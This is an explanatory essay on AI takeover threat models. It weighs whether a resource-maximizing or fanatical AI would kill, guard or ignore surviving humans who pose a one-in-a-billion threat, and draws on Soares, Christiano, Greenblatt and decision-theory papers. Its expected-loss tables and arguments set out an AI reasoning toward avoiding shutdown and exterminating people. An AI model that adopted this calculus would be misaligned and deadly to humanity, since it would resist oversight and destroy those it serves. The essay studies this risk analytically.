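# Would an AI Kill Humans over a One-in-a-Billion Chance of Interference?

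## The question and the ideas it needs

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to people after an AI took control of the world. Part of the disagreement concerns very small risks. Suppose the AI runs the power grids, factories and weapons, and some humans are still alive. It estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that those humans will ever interfere with its plans. Would that be reason enough to kill them?

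The figure comes from an online exchange between two AI safety researchers. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave reasons to expect that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Paul Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce its chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion, using less than a trillionth of its resources. He meant the number to count against killing, since the whole matter looked to him like a rounding error for a very powerful AI. Some decision rules ignore rounding errors, but under others a rounding error can determine what the agent does.

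### Two ways humans could interfere

Human interference means anything people might do to reduce what the AI achieves. They could act against it directly, by switching it off, rewriting it or attacking the machines it runs on. Or they could build a second AI that competes with the first.

An AI with almost any goal would prefer not to be shut down and not to face a rival of similar power. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. An AI that someone shuts down will probably not reach its goal, so it has a reason to keep running even if it has no survival instinct. A rival could force it to share the universe's resources, or could destroy it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect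 such an AI, even if it hates no one, to end people's ability to build competitors and to trouble it, for example by making sure that nobody can set off nuclear weapons near its installations.

Soares thinks a rival AI would be a more serious danger to the AI than humans themselves. Humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, but the next superintelligence that humanity built could be a real problem. If that is right, most of the remaining threat to a securely established AI probably comes from a competitor. Even an AI with modest wants would face this threat. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a single solar system could still worry that humans might build something that would compete for it.

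The "almost" in "almost any goal" matters because resources and influence are less helpful to an agent whose goal is to do nothing, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They also report that some critics accept some of the supposedly convergent steps and reject others. This report needs only a weak version of the idea, which is that, other things equal, the AI would rather nobody interfered. That leaves open how much it would give up to make interference less likely. Answering that requires a way to compare a certain loss with a small chance of a large one.

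### Utility, and whether it has a limit

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with numbers. The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and it need not correspond to pleasure, welfare or anything the agent feels. When an agent cannot be sure what its choice will lead to, the standard rule is to compare expected utilities. One lists the possible outcomes of an option, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

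EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the option with the highest total.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the rule with a choice between two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves no one. If each life saved counts as one unit of utility, Charity A has an expected utility of 1 and Charity B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. The maximizer therefore gives to B, even though B has a 99% chance of saving no one.

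Much depends on whether utility has an upper limit. If utility is unbounded, then for any outcome, another could be many times better. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, state this precisely by requiring that, for any finite payoff and any number n, some other finite payoff is more than n times as valuable. Lives saved meet this condition if each one counts as much as the last and the number that could be saved has no limit.

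Bounded utility has a fixed maximum, which further gains can approach but never pass. For example, an AI that wants galaxies might have a utility of x/(x + 1) for holding x of them. One galaxy gives it 0.5, nine give it 0.9 and ninety-nine give it 0.99. This AI always wants another galaxy, but once it has nine, all the galaxies it could add are together worth less than 0.1 to it.

### Fanaticism and ordinary caution

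With no ceiling on utility, the expected-utility rule has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Kosonen extends the charity example to a Charity Z, which offers a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected utility is again 10. The maximizer would let one person die for a chance that is, for any practical purpose, nil. The general principle behind this choice goes by the name of fanaticism:

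*For any probability p above zero, and any finite utility u, there is a finite utility U so large that probability p of U (and otherwise nothing) is better than u for certain.*

Anyone who accepts both unbounded utility and the expected-utility rule must also accept fanaticism. The gamble has an expected utility of p × U, so it beats the sure thing whenever U is greater than u/p, and unbounded utility guarantees that such a U exists. If u is 100 and p is one in a billion, any U above 100 billion is enough. For the galaxy-collecting AI, however, no prize can be worth more than 1, so a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is worth at most a billionth. With nine galaxies, it already has 0.9 for certain, so it 
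keeps them rather than gamble.

U is always finite, so this involves no infinite values. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) traces the current use of the word "fanaticism" to Nick Bostrom and Nicholas Beckstead. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same principle "recklessness". Both names are pejorative, but the principle has serious defenders. Wilkinson argues for it from premises weaker than the expected-utility rule. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against it without giving up some very plausible principle.

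Fanaticism can apply to losses as well as gains, and a threat is a chance of loss. An agent that Beckstead and Thomas would call negatively reckless accepts any finite harm for certain to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently greater harm. This version requires utility to have no lower limit, while the version for gains requires it to have no upper limit, but the two are close for an AI that already controls the world. If the AI expects to gain the universe and humans prevent it, it loses whatever the universe was worth to it. That loss could be arbitrarily large if there is no limit to how much the universe could be worth to the AI.

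People often confuse fanaticism with the much milder idea that small probabilities can matter. Kosonen's informal description of fanaticism, that tiny probabilities of great value "can matter a great deal", could describe either. The milder idea is the reasoning behind insurance and smoke alarms. Suppose a $300,000 house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, and a $20 alarm would halve that chance. The alarm would save its owner $150 in expectation, so it is worth buying.

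If the risk of fire is lower and nothing else changes, the alarm is worth less. At a one in 7,500 chance of fire, it saves an average of $20, which is exactly what it costs. At one in a billion, it saves a small fraction of a cent, and the owner who cares only about money should not buy it. In general, a precaution that costs c and removes a probability p of losing L is worth taking when p × L is greater than c. So for any fixed c and L, there is a threshold probability, c/L, below which the precaution is not worth taking.

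Fanaticism reverses the order. It is the view that for any probability, however small, some stake would be large enough to outweigh it. This is a far stronger claim than anything an insurance company relies on, and a person can hold the milder view while thinking the stronger one absurd.

An AI could therefore kill over a one-in-a-billion risk without being a fanatic, if it stood to lose more than a billion times what it would lose by killing. An AI with a universe to lose might well face that ratio, especially if killing took few resources compared with guarding, which means leaving people alive while watching and restricting them. Bounded utility may not prevent this, because, as Kosonen notes, a very high bound can still lead to choices that look fanatical. But if a precaution always requires the same sacrifice, there is some still smaller risk at which no possible stake would justify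 it to an AI with bounded utility, while a large enough stake would still justify it to a fanatical AI.

Intuition is an uneven guide to small risks. Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper mentions the risk of being hit by a car on the way to the shops. Staying at home to avoid it would be unreasonably timid. People also err in the opposite direction. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and takes such results as grounds for distrusting the intuition that fanaticism must be false. That inference seems a little hasty, because a 1% chance is ten million times larger than one in a billion. The experiment shows people neglecting a risk that an ordinarily cautious person would insure against, which bears only loosely on whether anyone should heed the very smallest risks.

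Some agents might ignore such risks. A probability threshold is a level of probability below which an agent treats a possibility as if it could not happen. Philosophers call the use of such a threshold Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. In the simplest version, which the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls "naive discounting", the agent assumes that outcomes below the threshold will not occur and maximizes expected utility over the rest. The French mathematicians Buffon and Condorcet proposed thresholds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 144,768 respectively, according to a *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future. An agent using either threshold would ignore a one-in-a-billion threat, though critics object to setting any such threshold.

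An agent reflects when it examines its own goals and decision rule and is able to change them. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon hold that a system with general intelligence in the full sense would reflect, and so might not keep its original goal. Reflection could also change its decision rule, so an AI that starts out ignoring tiny probabilities might later take them into account, or the reverse.

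### What the question takes for granted

The question assumes that the AI is able to kill humans and that it does not care much about them. The second assumption is contested. Soares wrote about an AI that is wholly indifferent. In the same exchange, Christiano objected that there are many plausible ways for a mind to care slightly, for better or worse, about the civilization that created it, and that because sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference would outweigh the gain from killing them. Soares had already argued in his post that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. In his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he did not count it as survival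 if the AI replaced people with an optimized imitation of them, and he declined to go deeper into the question there. Both rely on judgements about how minds form preferences, and neither offers an experiment that would settle the dispute. Assuming that the AI cares little about humans isolates the effect of the small risk, because an AI that valued human survival would weigh that survival against the risk, and one that disliked humans could act without it.

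Researchers also dispute whether real AI systems will resemble expected-utility maximizers, or even have goals in the relevant sense. Bales and colleagues laid out the positions in January 2024. Carlsmith argues that systems which pursue goals are very useful for complex tasks, so designers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally. Drexler replies that building advanced systems without such goals is both possible and desirable. Others rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose preferences do not fit together leaves itself open to bad results and so has reason to become more like a maximizer. Christiano suspects that most minds do not have very coherent or simple preferences.

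Some researchers are trying to make sure that the maximizer never gets built. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes work on agents that have no utility function. If such designs prevail, expected utility will be a poor description of how advanced AI behaves. It could also mislead for a system that maximizes only roughly. In most decisions, such a system would make the same choice as an exact maximizer, because the better option is better by a wide margin. But when a one-in-a-billion chance is weighed against a whole universe, a slight difference in the rule, such as a ceiling on utility or rounding down, can reverse the choice.

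## A resource-maximizing AI facing a one-in-a-billion threat

The simplest case is an AI whose utility is proportional to the resources it controls, so that the billionth galaxy adds as much as the first. For this AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a billionth of everything for certain. A billionth of the universe is a great deal, which seems to give the AI a strong motive to remove the threat, but every way of removing it would also use up or risk some share of the same universe.

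### The exchange over guarding

Soares's argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* starts with the AI's pursuit of energy, which could kill people even if they were harmless. An AI could grow a little faster at the start by burning plants, animals and people as fuel. It could then set out into space earlier and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range. If the AI also enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had any use for human bodies.

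Soares also considers the rival AI that surviving people might build. He thinks taking people apart would probably be easier than making the first AI's whole infrastructure robust against that rival. Killing people would also be much easier than surveillance, in his view. He explains in a footnote that monitors would have to detect and stop attempts to build a rival while clever people tried to defeat the monitors.

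He gave no numbers for any of this, and Christiano began his reply by asking for some. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year. He put the resources needed to make people harmless at less than a trillionth of a civilization's total.

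Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered the footnote about surveillance. He wrote that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards could also staff people's homes and run their local infrastructure. This would not take much energy compared with what human bodies use, let alone a trillionth of the AI's resources.

A rough calculation supports Shulman on the energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the human share is about two parts in a quadrillion. Even if growing food multiplied that by a hundred and the guards doubled the result, the total would be less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. This estimate covers only the energy required, not whether the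 guards would succeed.

The other figures are guesses. Christiano wrote that he had not thought much about the question, and Soares confirmed that he had not either. Nobody in the exchange derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a model of what guarded humans could do.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was war between AIs. A peaceful society of AIs would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI at war with an equal could lose a large part of everything by moving a few days later than its enemy, so it might grab resources that people need to live. A weak AI might also kill many people while taking over, either by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down or because it had no reliable way to make them harmless without killing them. Some AIs might also have motives other than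 gaining resources, such as wanting the Earth in particular for a giant data centre or disliking people.

A resource maximizer has no special interest in the Earth and no dislike of anyone, but it could easily be weak or at war. In either case, it could lose a tenth of the resources it would otherwise get by sparing people, so a one-in-a-billion threat matters only for an AI that has already won.

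### Ignoring, guarding and killing compared

We can compare the AI's options by measuring each loss as a share of everything the AI could ever gain. We assume that successful interference would make it lose all of that. This treats people as more dangerous than Christiano did, since he had only serious inconvenience in mind. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

If the AI ignores the threat, it uses no resources and runs a 10⁻⁹ chance of losing everything. If it guards people, it uses 10⁻¹² of its resources and cuts that chance to 10⁻¹⁰. If it kills them, it uses the same amount and ends the threat, but there is a 10⁻⁸ chance that the attack goes badly wrong. For instance, some people might survive long enough to launch missiles or rush a rival AI into operation. The last row of the table shows what happens when the AI has a much safer way to kill.

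| Option | Resources spent | Chance of losing everything | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the threat | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Guard | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Kill, with a risky attack | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kill, with a safe attack | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

When the attack is risky, guarding against the threat is the AI's best option. The AI expects to lose about a tenth as much by guarding as by ignoring the threat, and about a hundredth as much as by killing humans. Killing is the worst option because the attack is ten times as dangerous to the AI as the threat it removes.

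Now suppose the AI has become so strong that the attack cannot go wrong, and that killing leaves a threat of only 10⁻¹³, perhaps from people it failed to find. The expected loss from killing is then about a ninetieth of the expected loss from guarding, so the AI kills. It does so because its means of killing have improved, although the humans are no more dangerous than before.

The choice between guarding and killing does not depend on the one-in-a-billion figure at all, because that figure enters only the cost of ignoring the threat. Write c for the resources that an option uses and r for the chance of disaster that comes with it. The AI kills rather than guards when

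c(kill) + r(kill) < c(guard) + r(guard)

where r(kill) covers both a failed attack and any threat from survivors. If the two options use the same resources, the AI simply picks the one with the smaller chance of disaster. Here the dividing line is one in ten billion. An attack safer than that beats guarding, and a more dangerous one does not. So "one in a billion" settles nothing until someone compares it with equally small costs and risks on the other side.

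In practice, the risk of attacking people and the risk of guarding them would probably both fall as the AI grew stronger. Ryan Greenblatt discusses the earlier, more dangerous stage in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), an essay that estimates how many people would die if an AI seized power. One commenter on the essay's forum copy argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity has to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. The commenter thought such an AI would do better to release an engineered virus as soon as there were enough robots, because its later plans would then be simpler. Greenblatt replied that early mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that the AI could build up its power slowly instead. He argued that by the time it could kill everyone safely, doing so would hardly improve its prospects.

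That reply is persuasive about timing, but "hardly" isn't very reassuring when the AI cares only about maximizing resources. Such an AI would kill humans even if doing so improved its prospects by only one part in a trillion, as long as nothing weighed against it.

The AI may well have some reason not to attack. If it guards people, it can still kill them later, but it cannot undo killing them, so it has a reason to wait if it is unsure whether its attack is safe. Living people might also be useful. Shulman mentioned trade, science and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that keeping people alive would one day bring the AI a hundredth of everything, perhaps in a bargain with an alien civilization. That chance is worth 10⁻¹⁰ of everything, just enough to make guarding better than even the safe attack. Soares found it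 plausible that an AI would sell human minds to aliens, but he pictured it selling stored brain-states, which would not require keeping people alive.

The resources that people use also give the AI a reason to kill them, and that reason may outweigh the threat. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive, in shelters if necessary, would slow the AI's expansion by less than a year and probably by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth itself intact would slow it by more, though he expects less than three years and probably less than one, for a loss of around a billionth. If the loss is a full billionth, at the upper end, then ignoring people and guarding them each lose the AI an extra 10⁻⁹, since people stay alive either way. Guarding still beats the risky attack by about nine to one, but the safe attack now beats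 guarding by a thousand to one. Most of that advantage comes from the AI's wish to expand quickly, and the threat that remains under guard is only a tenth as strong a motive.

### When the size of the stakes matters

The size of the universe makes no difference to how the AI in the table ranks its options, although people often reason that a universe is so valuable that even a one-in-a-billion risk to it must justify almost anything. Let V be the value of everything the AI could gain. The expected loss is 10⁻⁹ × V from ignoring the threat and 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ × V from guarding. Every other entry in the column is also a multiple of V, so V cancels out of the comparison. An AI that can gain one planet therefore ranks the options in the same order as an AI that can gain a billion galaxies.

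The order can change if some loss does not grow with V. The loss from guarding people might not. If watching eight billion people takes a fixed amount of metal and energy, that amount becomes a smaller share of the AI's total as its prospects grow. A more important case is an AI that cares a little about people, because the order then depends on whether its regard for them grows with V.

Suppose first that the AI's regard for people is a fixed amount h. Its utility is R + h while people live and R once they are dead, where R is the resources it controls. If it can only ignore the threat or kill safely, it kills when V exceeds a billion times h, because killing removes a 10⁻⁹ chance of losing V. If it can also guard against the threat, killing removes only the remaining risk, about 10⁻¹⁰, so V must exceed about ten billion times h. In both cases, a large enough universe outweighs the regard.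 This is ordinary expected-utility arithmetic rather than fanaticism, because the probability is fixed and V is finite.

A reader commenting on the essay by Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 units for every star it can use as it likes. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion units, as much as eight million stars are worth to it. The reader argued that such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But it would still kill everyone over a one-in-a-billion threat if it stood to gain more than eight million billion stars. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is 80,000 galaxies, or 800,000 if guarding is available. An AI with a billion galaxies in reach would be far past either threshold.

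Suppose instead that the AI values people's survival at a fixed share, k, of the total. Its utility is R × (1 + k) while people live and R once they are dead. V cancels again, so the size of the universe doesn't affect the choice. The AI spares people as long as k is greater than the risk that killing them would remove. If k is a billionth, it keeps them alive under guard, because the remaining threat is only a tenth of a billionth. If k is a trillionth, it kills them.

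Greenblatt's hopes for human survival depend partly on the AI caring about people in proportion to its resources. He uses "slight" caring to mean that the AI would spend between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources on keeping people alive, even after learning how rich it is. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called this a fallacy, arguing that if saving the Earth takes one galaxy, the AI must give up a whole galaxy, even if there are a billion others. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than making one purchase in a hundred an apple. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about people might find something it would rather do with every galaxy.

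Greenblatt answered that the commenter was describing a slight preference, which was not what he had meant. He pointed out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about not killing people who are already alive as well as about how matter ends up arranged. Another critic replied that this kind of insensitivity to scale may exist in human minds but is unlikely to survive in a superintelligence, because a mind that applied it generally would be much worse at many other tasks.

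The critics are right about the AI in the table, whose utility contains nothing but resources. It is much less clear whether they are right about the AIs people will build, since an AI could refuse to kill existing people and still weigh large numbers correctly, just as a person can refuse to murder for money and still count money correctly. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs will intrinsically care enough to devote more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keeping humans alive. One part in ten billion is also the share at which regard for humans would just outweigh the threat from guarded people in the table. The reader who supplied the star figures was more pessimistic, and estimated a chance of only about 1% that training would leave an AI with a suitable preference of its own.

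If an AI has no regard for people, it won't spare them just because doing so would take few resources. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so asking an AI to leave a gap for Earth in the shell it builds around the Sun is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, to hand over $77. Arnault could afford it, but he has no reason to. Earth's sunlight would be a vastly smaller share of what an AI could collect from many galaxies. That share might be small enough for an AI with even a trillionth of regard for people to spare them, but it would make no difference to an AI with none.

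### Attacks that stay expensive to defend against

Guarding wins in the table partly because it takes few resources, but it may take many. Some attacks take far fewer resources to launch than to stop, and greater intelligence might not reverse that. If protecting the AI against one of them took a millionth of its resources, that would be a thousand times the billionth it could save. The AI would then forgo the protection and choose between ignoring people and killing them. It would ignore them if attacking them were risky and kill them if attacking them were safe.

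Soares had something like this in mind when he asked why an AI would leave clever antagonists at its rear. But the two defences he compared with killing scale differently. Making all of the AI's infrastructure robust takes more resources as the AI acquires more, because every new installation needs its own protection, whereas watching people takes more only if there are more people. An AI that owned a galaxy might find it impractical to harden all of it but easy to watch one inhabited planet. So to succeed, an attack would have to be hard to detect where it began and hard for its target to withstand.

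The only example Soares gives is a rival AI, and several commenters under *But why would the AI kill us?* doubted that it is a valid example. One argued that a superintelligence could confiscate every advanced chip, and that people would not build a competitor without them. Another suggested destroying all human technology, because eight billion people without it would not produce a superintelligence any time soon, but admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive. A third doubted that people could compete even with their technology intact, because a superintelligence would be much better at building its own successors. If so, a rival built by humans is mainly a danger during the transition, before the first AI has full control.

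The reply still has some force, because the guards have to be so reliable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that they can't stop some method of attack, and that if such a method exists, people have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding it and succeeding with it. The threat is then 10⁻¹⁰, as in the table. It would be larger if the AI were slightly less confident in the guards or thought people slightly more ingenious. But the AI's plan for killing people could also have an overlooked flaw, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is just as hard to rule out.

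The AI would also have to keep guarding against humans, whereas an attack on them needs to succeed only once. To keep the total threat at 10⁻¹⁰ for a billion years, it would have to hold the average risk to 10⁻¹⁹ a year. But people on one planet can do less and less harm to an AI that is spreading through the galaxies, so most of the danger from humans comes early, as does most of the danger in attacking them.

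### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

Existing estimates are personal judgements, and none separates fear of interference from an AI's other possible reasons to kill. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes probabilities of doom as gut feeling, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The figures below mostly concern what would happen if a later system took over.

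In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He later cut this to about 20%. In his 2025 essay for Redwood Research, which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, he estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation. He gave a takeover about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, meaning the death of every human within 300 years.

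The essay also divides its estimate by cause, giving a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction through heat, pollution and demand for materials. An AI's desire to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, contributes about 4%. If expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does. That 5% includes the case closest to this report's question, in which an AI lacks total dominance and kills people because they still threaten it slightly. It also includes deaths from fighting and from failed takeover attempts. On these numbers, an AI is much more likely to cause extinction through industrial expansion than by killing people to prevent interference.

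In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He remained fairly hopeful about trade, in which aliens or other powerful beings would give the AI something in return for keeping people alive.

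The philosopher William MacAskill was more optimistic in a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He put the chance that the human species survives past 2100, if AI disempowers it, at more than 50% and perhaps at 80% or more. He argued that it would be enough for a tiny fraction of AIs to care slightly about humans, because all of current civilization uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. He also thought that an AI seeking power would not need to kill everyone and that doing so deliberately would be wasteful. The safe attack in the table is an exception to that, and an AI that cared slightly about humans would spare them only if that concern outweighed the risk of leaving them alive.

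John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, gave a much higher estimate, expecting about 89% of people to die if an AI took over. He thought a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them, much as most airliner accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. One of his reasons was that people would resist desperately while an AI's industry boiled the oceans, and unless they won, the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. If Levin is right, the AI's expansion would itself increase the danger from humans, because people would have strong reason to interfere with an AI that damaged the Earth without protecting them.

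Levin also doubted that the AI would calculate like this. He observed that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. He expected some fraction of takeovers to follow that pattern, with the AI killing people even when doing so is very damaging and risky for itself.

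## An AI whose utility has no upper limit

A resource-maximizing AI always wants another galaxy, but the universe holds a limited number, so there is a limit to how much the AI can gain and how much humans can make it lose. Suppose instead that an AI's utility has no upper limit. Under the expected-utility rule, such an AI is fanatical, and it would take any tiny chance very seriously if enough depended on it. That includes a one-in-a-billion threat from humans, but also any tiny chance that it needs people alive.

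### From a certainty to one chance in a billion

Dropping the expected-utility rule is not enough to escape fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show why with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

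If each trade cuts the probability by more, the AI reaches the same point in fewer trades. Suppose the AI starts with one unit of resources for certain, and each trade multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.99.

| Trades accepted | Prize | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 80 | 10⁸⁰ | about 45% |
| 458 | 10⁴⁵⁸ | about 1% |
| 1,375 | 10¹³⁷⁵ | about one in a million |
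| 2,062 | 10²⁰⁶² | about one in a billion |

No single trade looks like a mistake, since the AI gives up only a hundredth of its chance of winning for a prize ten times as large. But after enough trades, it has exchanged a certain prize for almost no chance of winning a much larger one.

The same steps apply to losses, which matter when an AI faces a threat. A 99% chance of losing ten units is worse than losing one for certain, a 98% chance of losing 100 is worse than that, and so on. After 2,062 steps, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10²⁰⁶² units is worse than losing one unit for certain. An AI that accepts every step would therefore give up one unit to remove that risk, and if removing it required killing people, the AI would have a reason to kill them. Under the expected-utility rule, the same conclusion follows once the possible loss exceeds a billion units. The stepwise argument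 needs a far larger loss because it doesn't require the AI to multiply probabilities by utilities.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that there are three ways to respond, all unattractive. A reckless agent accepts every trade, including the final gamble. A timid agent refuses at least one trade, so for some prize, no increase in size makes up for a slight drop in probability, however strictly one defines "slight". The third kind of agent approves of every trade but still prefers the start to the finish, which violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. These are the only three responses because a finite number of slight reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero.

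Beckstead and Thomas find that timidity has odd results even when the probabilities are not especially small. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A redesign changes what happens when it runs, so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This looks like an obvious improvement. A second redesign raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to deny that this is better than the original machine, and so must reject one of the redesigns.

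Ordinary caution about risk does not stop an AI with unbounded utility from pursuing tiny chances of huge prizes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent replaces each probability p with a weight r(p) before multiplying by utility. If r(p) is p², a one-in-a-billion chance counts as one in 10¹⁸. The prize then has to be a billion times larger to tempt the agent, but if utility has no limit, there is always such a prize.

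### The case for accepting fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) uses the chain of trades but doesn't rely on it heavily. Wilkinson thinks refusing one of the trades is counterintuitive, but he sees nothing else obviously wrong with it, so he puts more weight on a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism.

Suppose an AI would keep one galaxy rather than take a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large. If some prize at the same odds would persuade it to give up a thousandth of a galaxy, its choices depend on scale, because it would refuse the same gamble with everything made a thousand times larger. If instead no prize at those odds would persuade it to give up any certain gain, even a speck of dust, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that the AI would not trade the higher chance of a speck for the lower chance of any number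 of universes. Wilkinson considers both results absurd.

Wilkinson is writing about moral value, where saving a second life is plausibly worth as much as saving the first. An AI's utility need not work like that. The galaxy collector with a utility of x/(x + 1) is coherent, even though its choices depend on scale. So Wilkinson's argument is much more relevant to whether people ought to be fanatical than to whether an AI will be.

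Another argument concerns things an agent cannot affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains it with a distant planet, but it also works with a probe that the AI has lost contact with. Suppose the AI can choose between a probability p of gaining a million galaxies and a much smaller probability q of gaining one. It should obviously take the first. But suppose the lost probe will gain one galaxy in exactly the circumstances in which the first option would succeed. Counting the probe's galaxy, the AI is choosing between a chance p of 1,000,001 galaxies and a slightly better chance, p + q, of one. If it still takes the first option, it has accepted a slightly lower probability for a larger prize, which is one of the devil's trades. If it refuses all such trades beyond some point, its choice must sometimes depend on what the lost probe might gain, even though the AI will never hear from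 it.

An AI could also become reckless because it is unsure of its own goal. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that is uncertain which theory of value is correct and handles that uncertainty with the expected-utility rule. If it also respects any preference that all the theories share, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that its overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory:

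u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because every weight is positive, the sum has no upper limit if any one theory has none. Designers who left an AI uncertain between several goals might therefore make it reckless by including one unlimited goal, even if they gave it a tiny weight.

### Where physics sets the limit

Removing the upper limit on an AI's utility makes little difference in a finite universe. The known universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if the first unit in the table were a single atom, the devil would run out of matter after eighty trades, with the AI's chance of winning still at about 45%. Smaller increases in the prize would allow more trades. If the prize rose by only 9% a trade, 2,062 trades would multiply it by about 10⁷⁷, and an AI that valued all atoms equally would accept every one, because 1.09 × 0.99 is more than 1. But this reasoning requires only a very large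 finite stake, and the resource maximizer already uses it.

The limit holds only if the AI is certain of the physics behind it, and a careful reasoner would not be. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that in a universe with the right structure, a computer that hibernated for longer and longer periods could run forever on finite energy. Our universe appears to have the wrong structure, but that could be wrong, and a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ is enough for the example. An expected-value maximizer that counts every life equally would fund the research.

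For an AI with unbounded utility, a tiny chance of a large enough gain outweighs everything else. Let V be the value of the whole universe as known physics describes it. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to some other physics, under which it could eventually gain 10¹⁰⁰ × V. That possibility contributes 10⁷⁰ × V to its expected utility. The known universe contributes at most V, even though the AI is almost certain that it is all there is.

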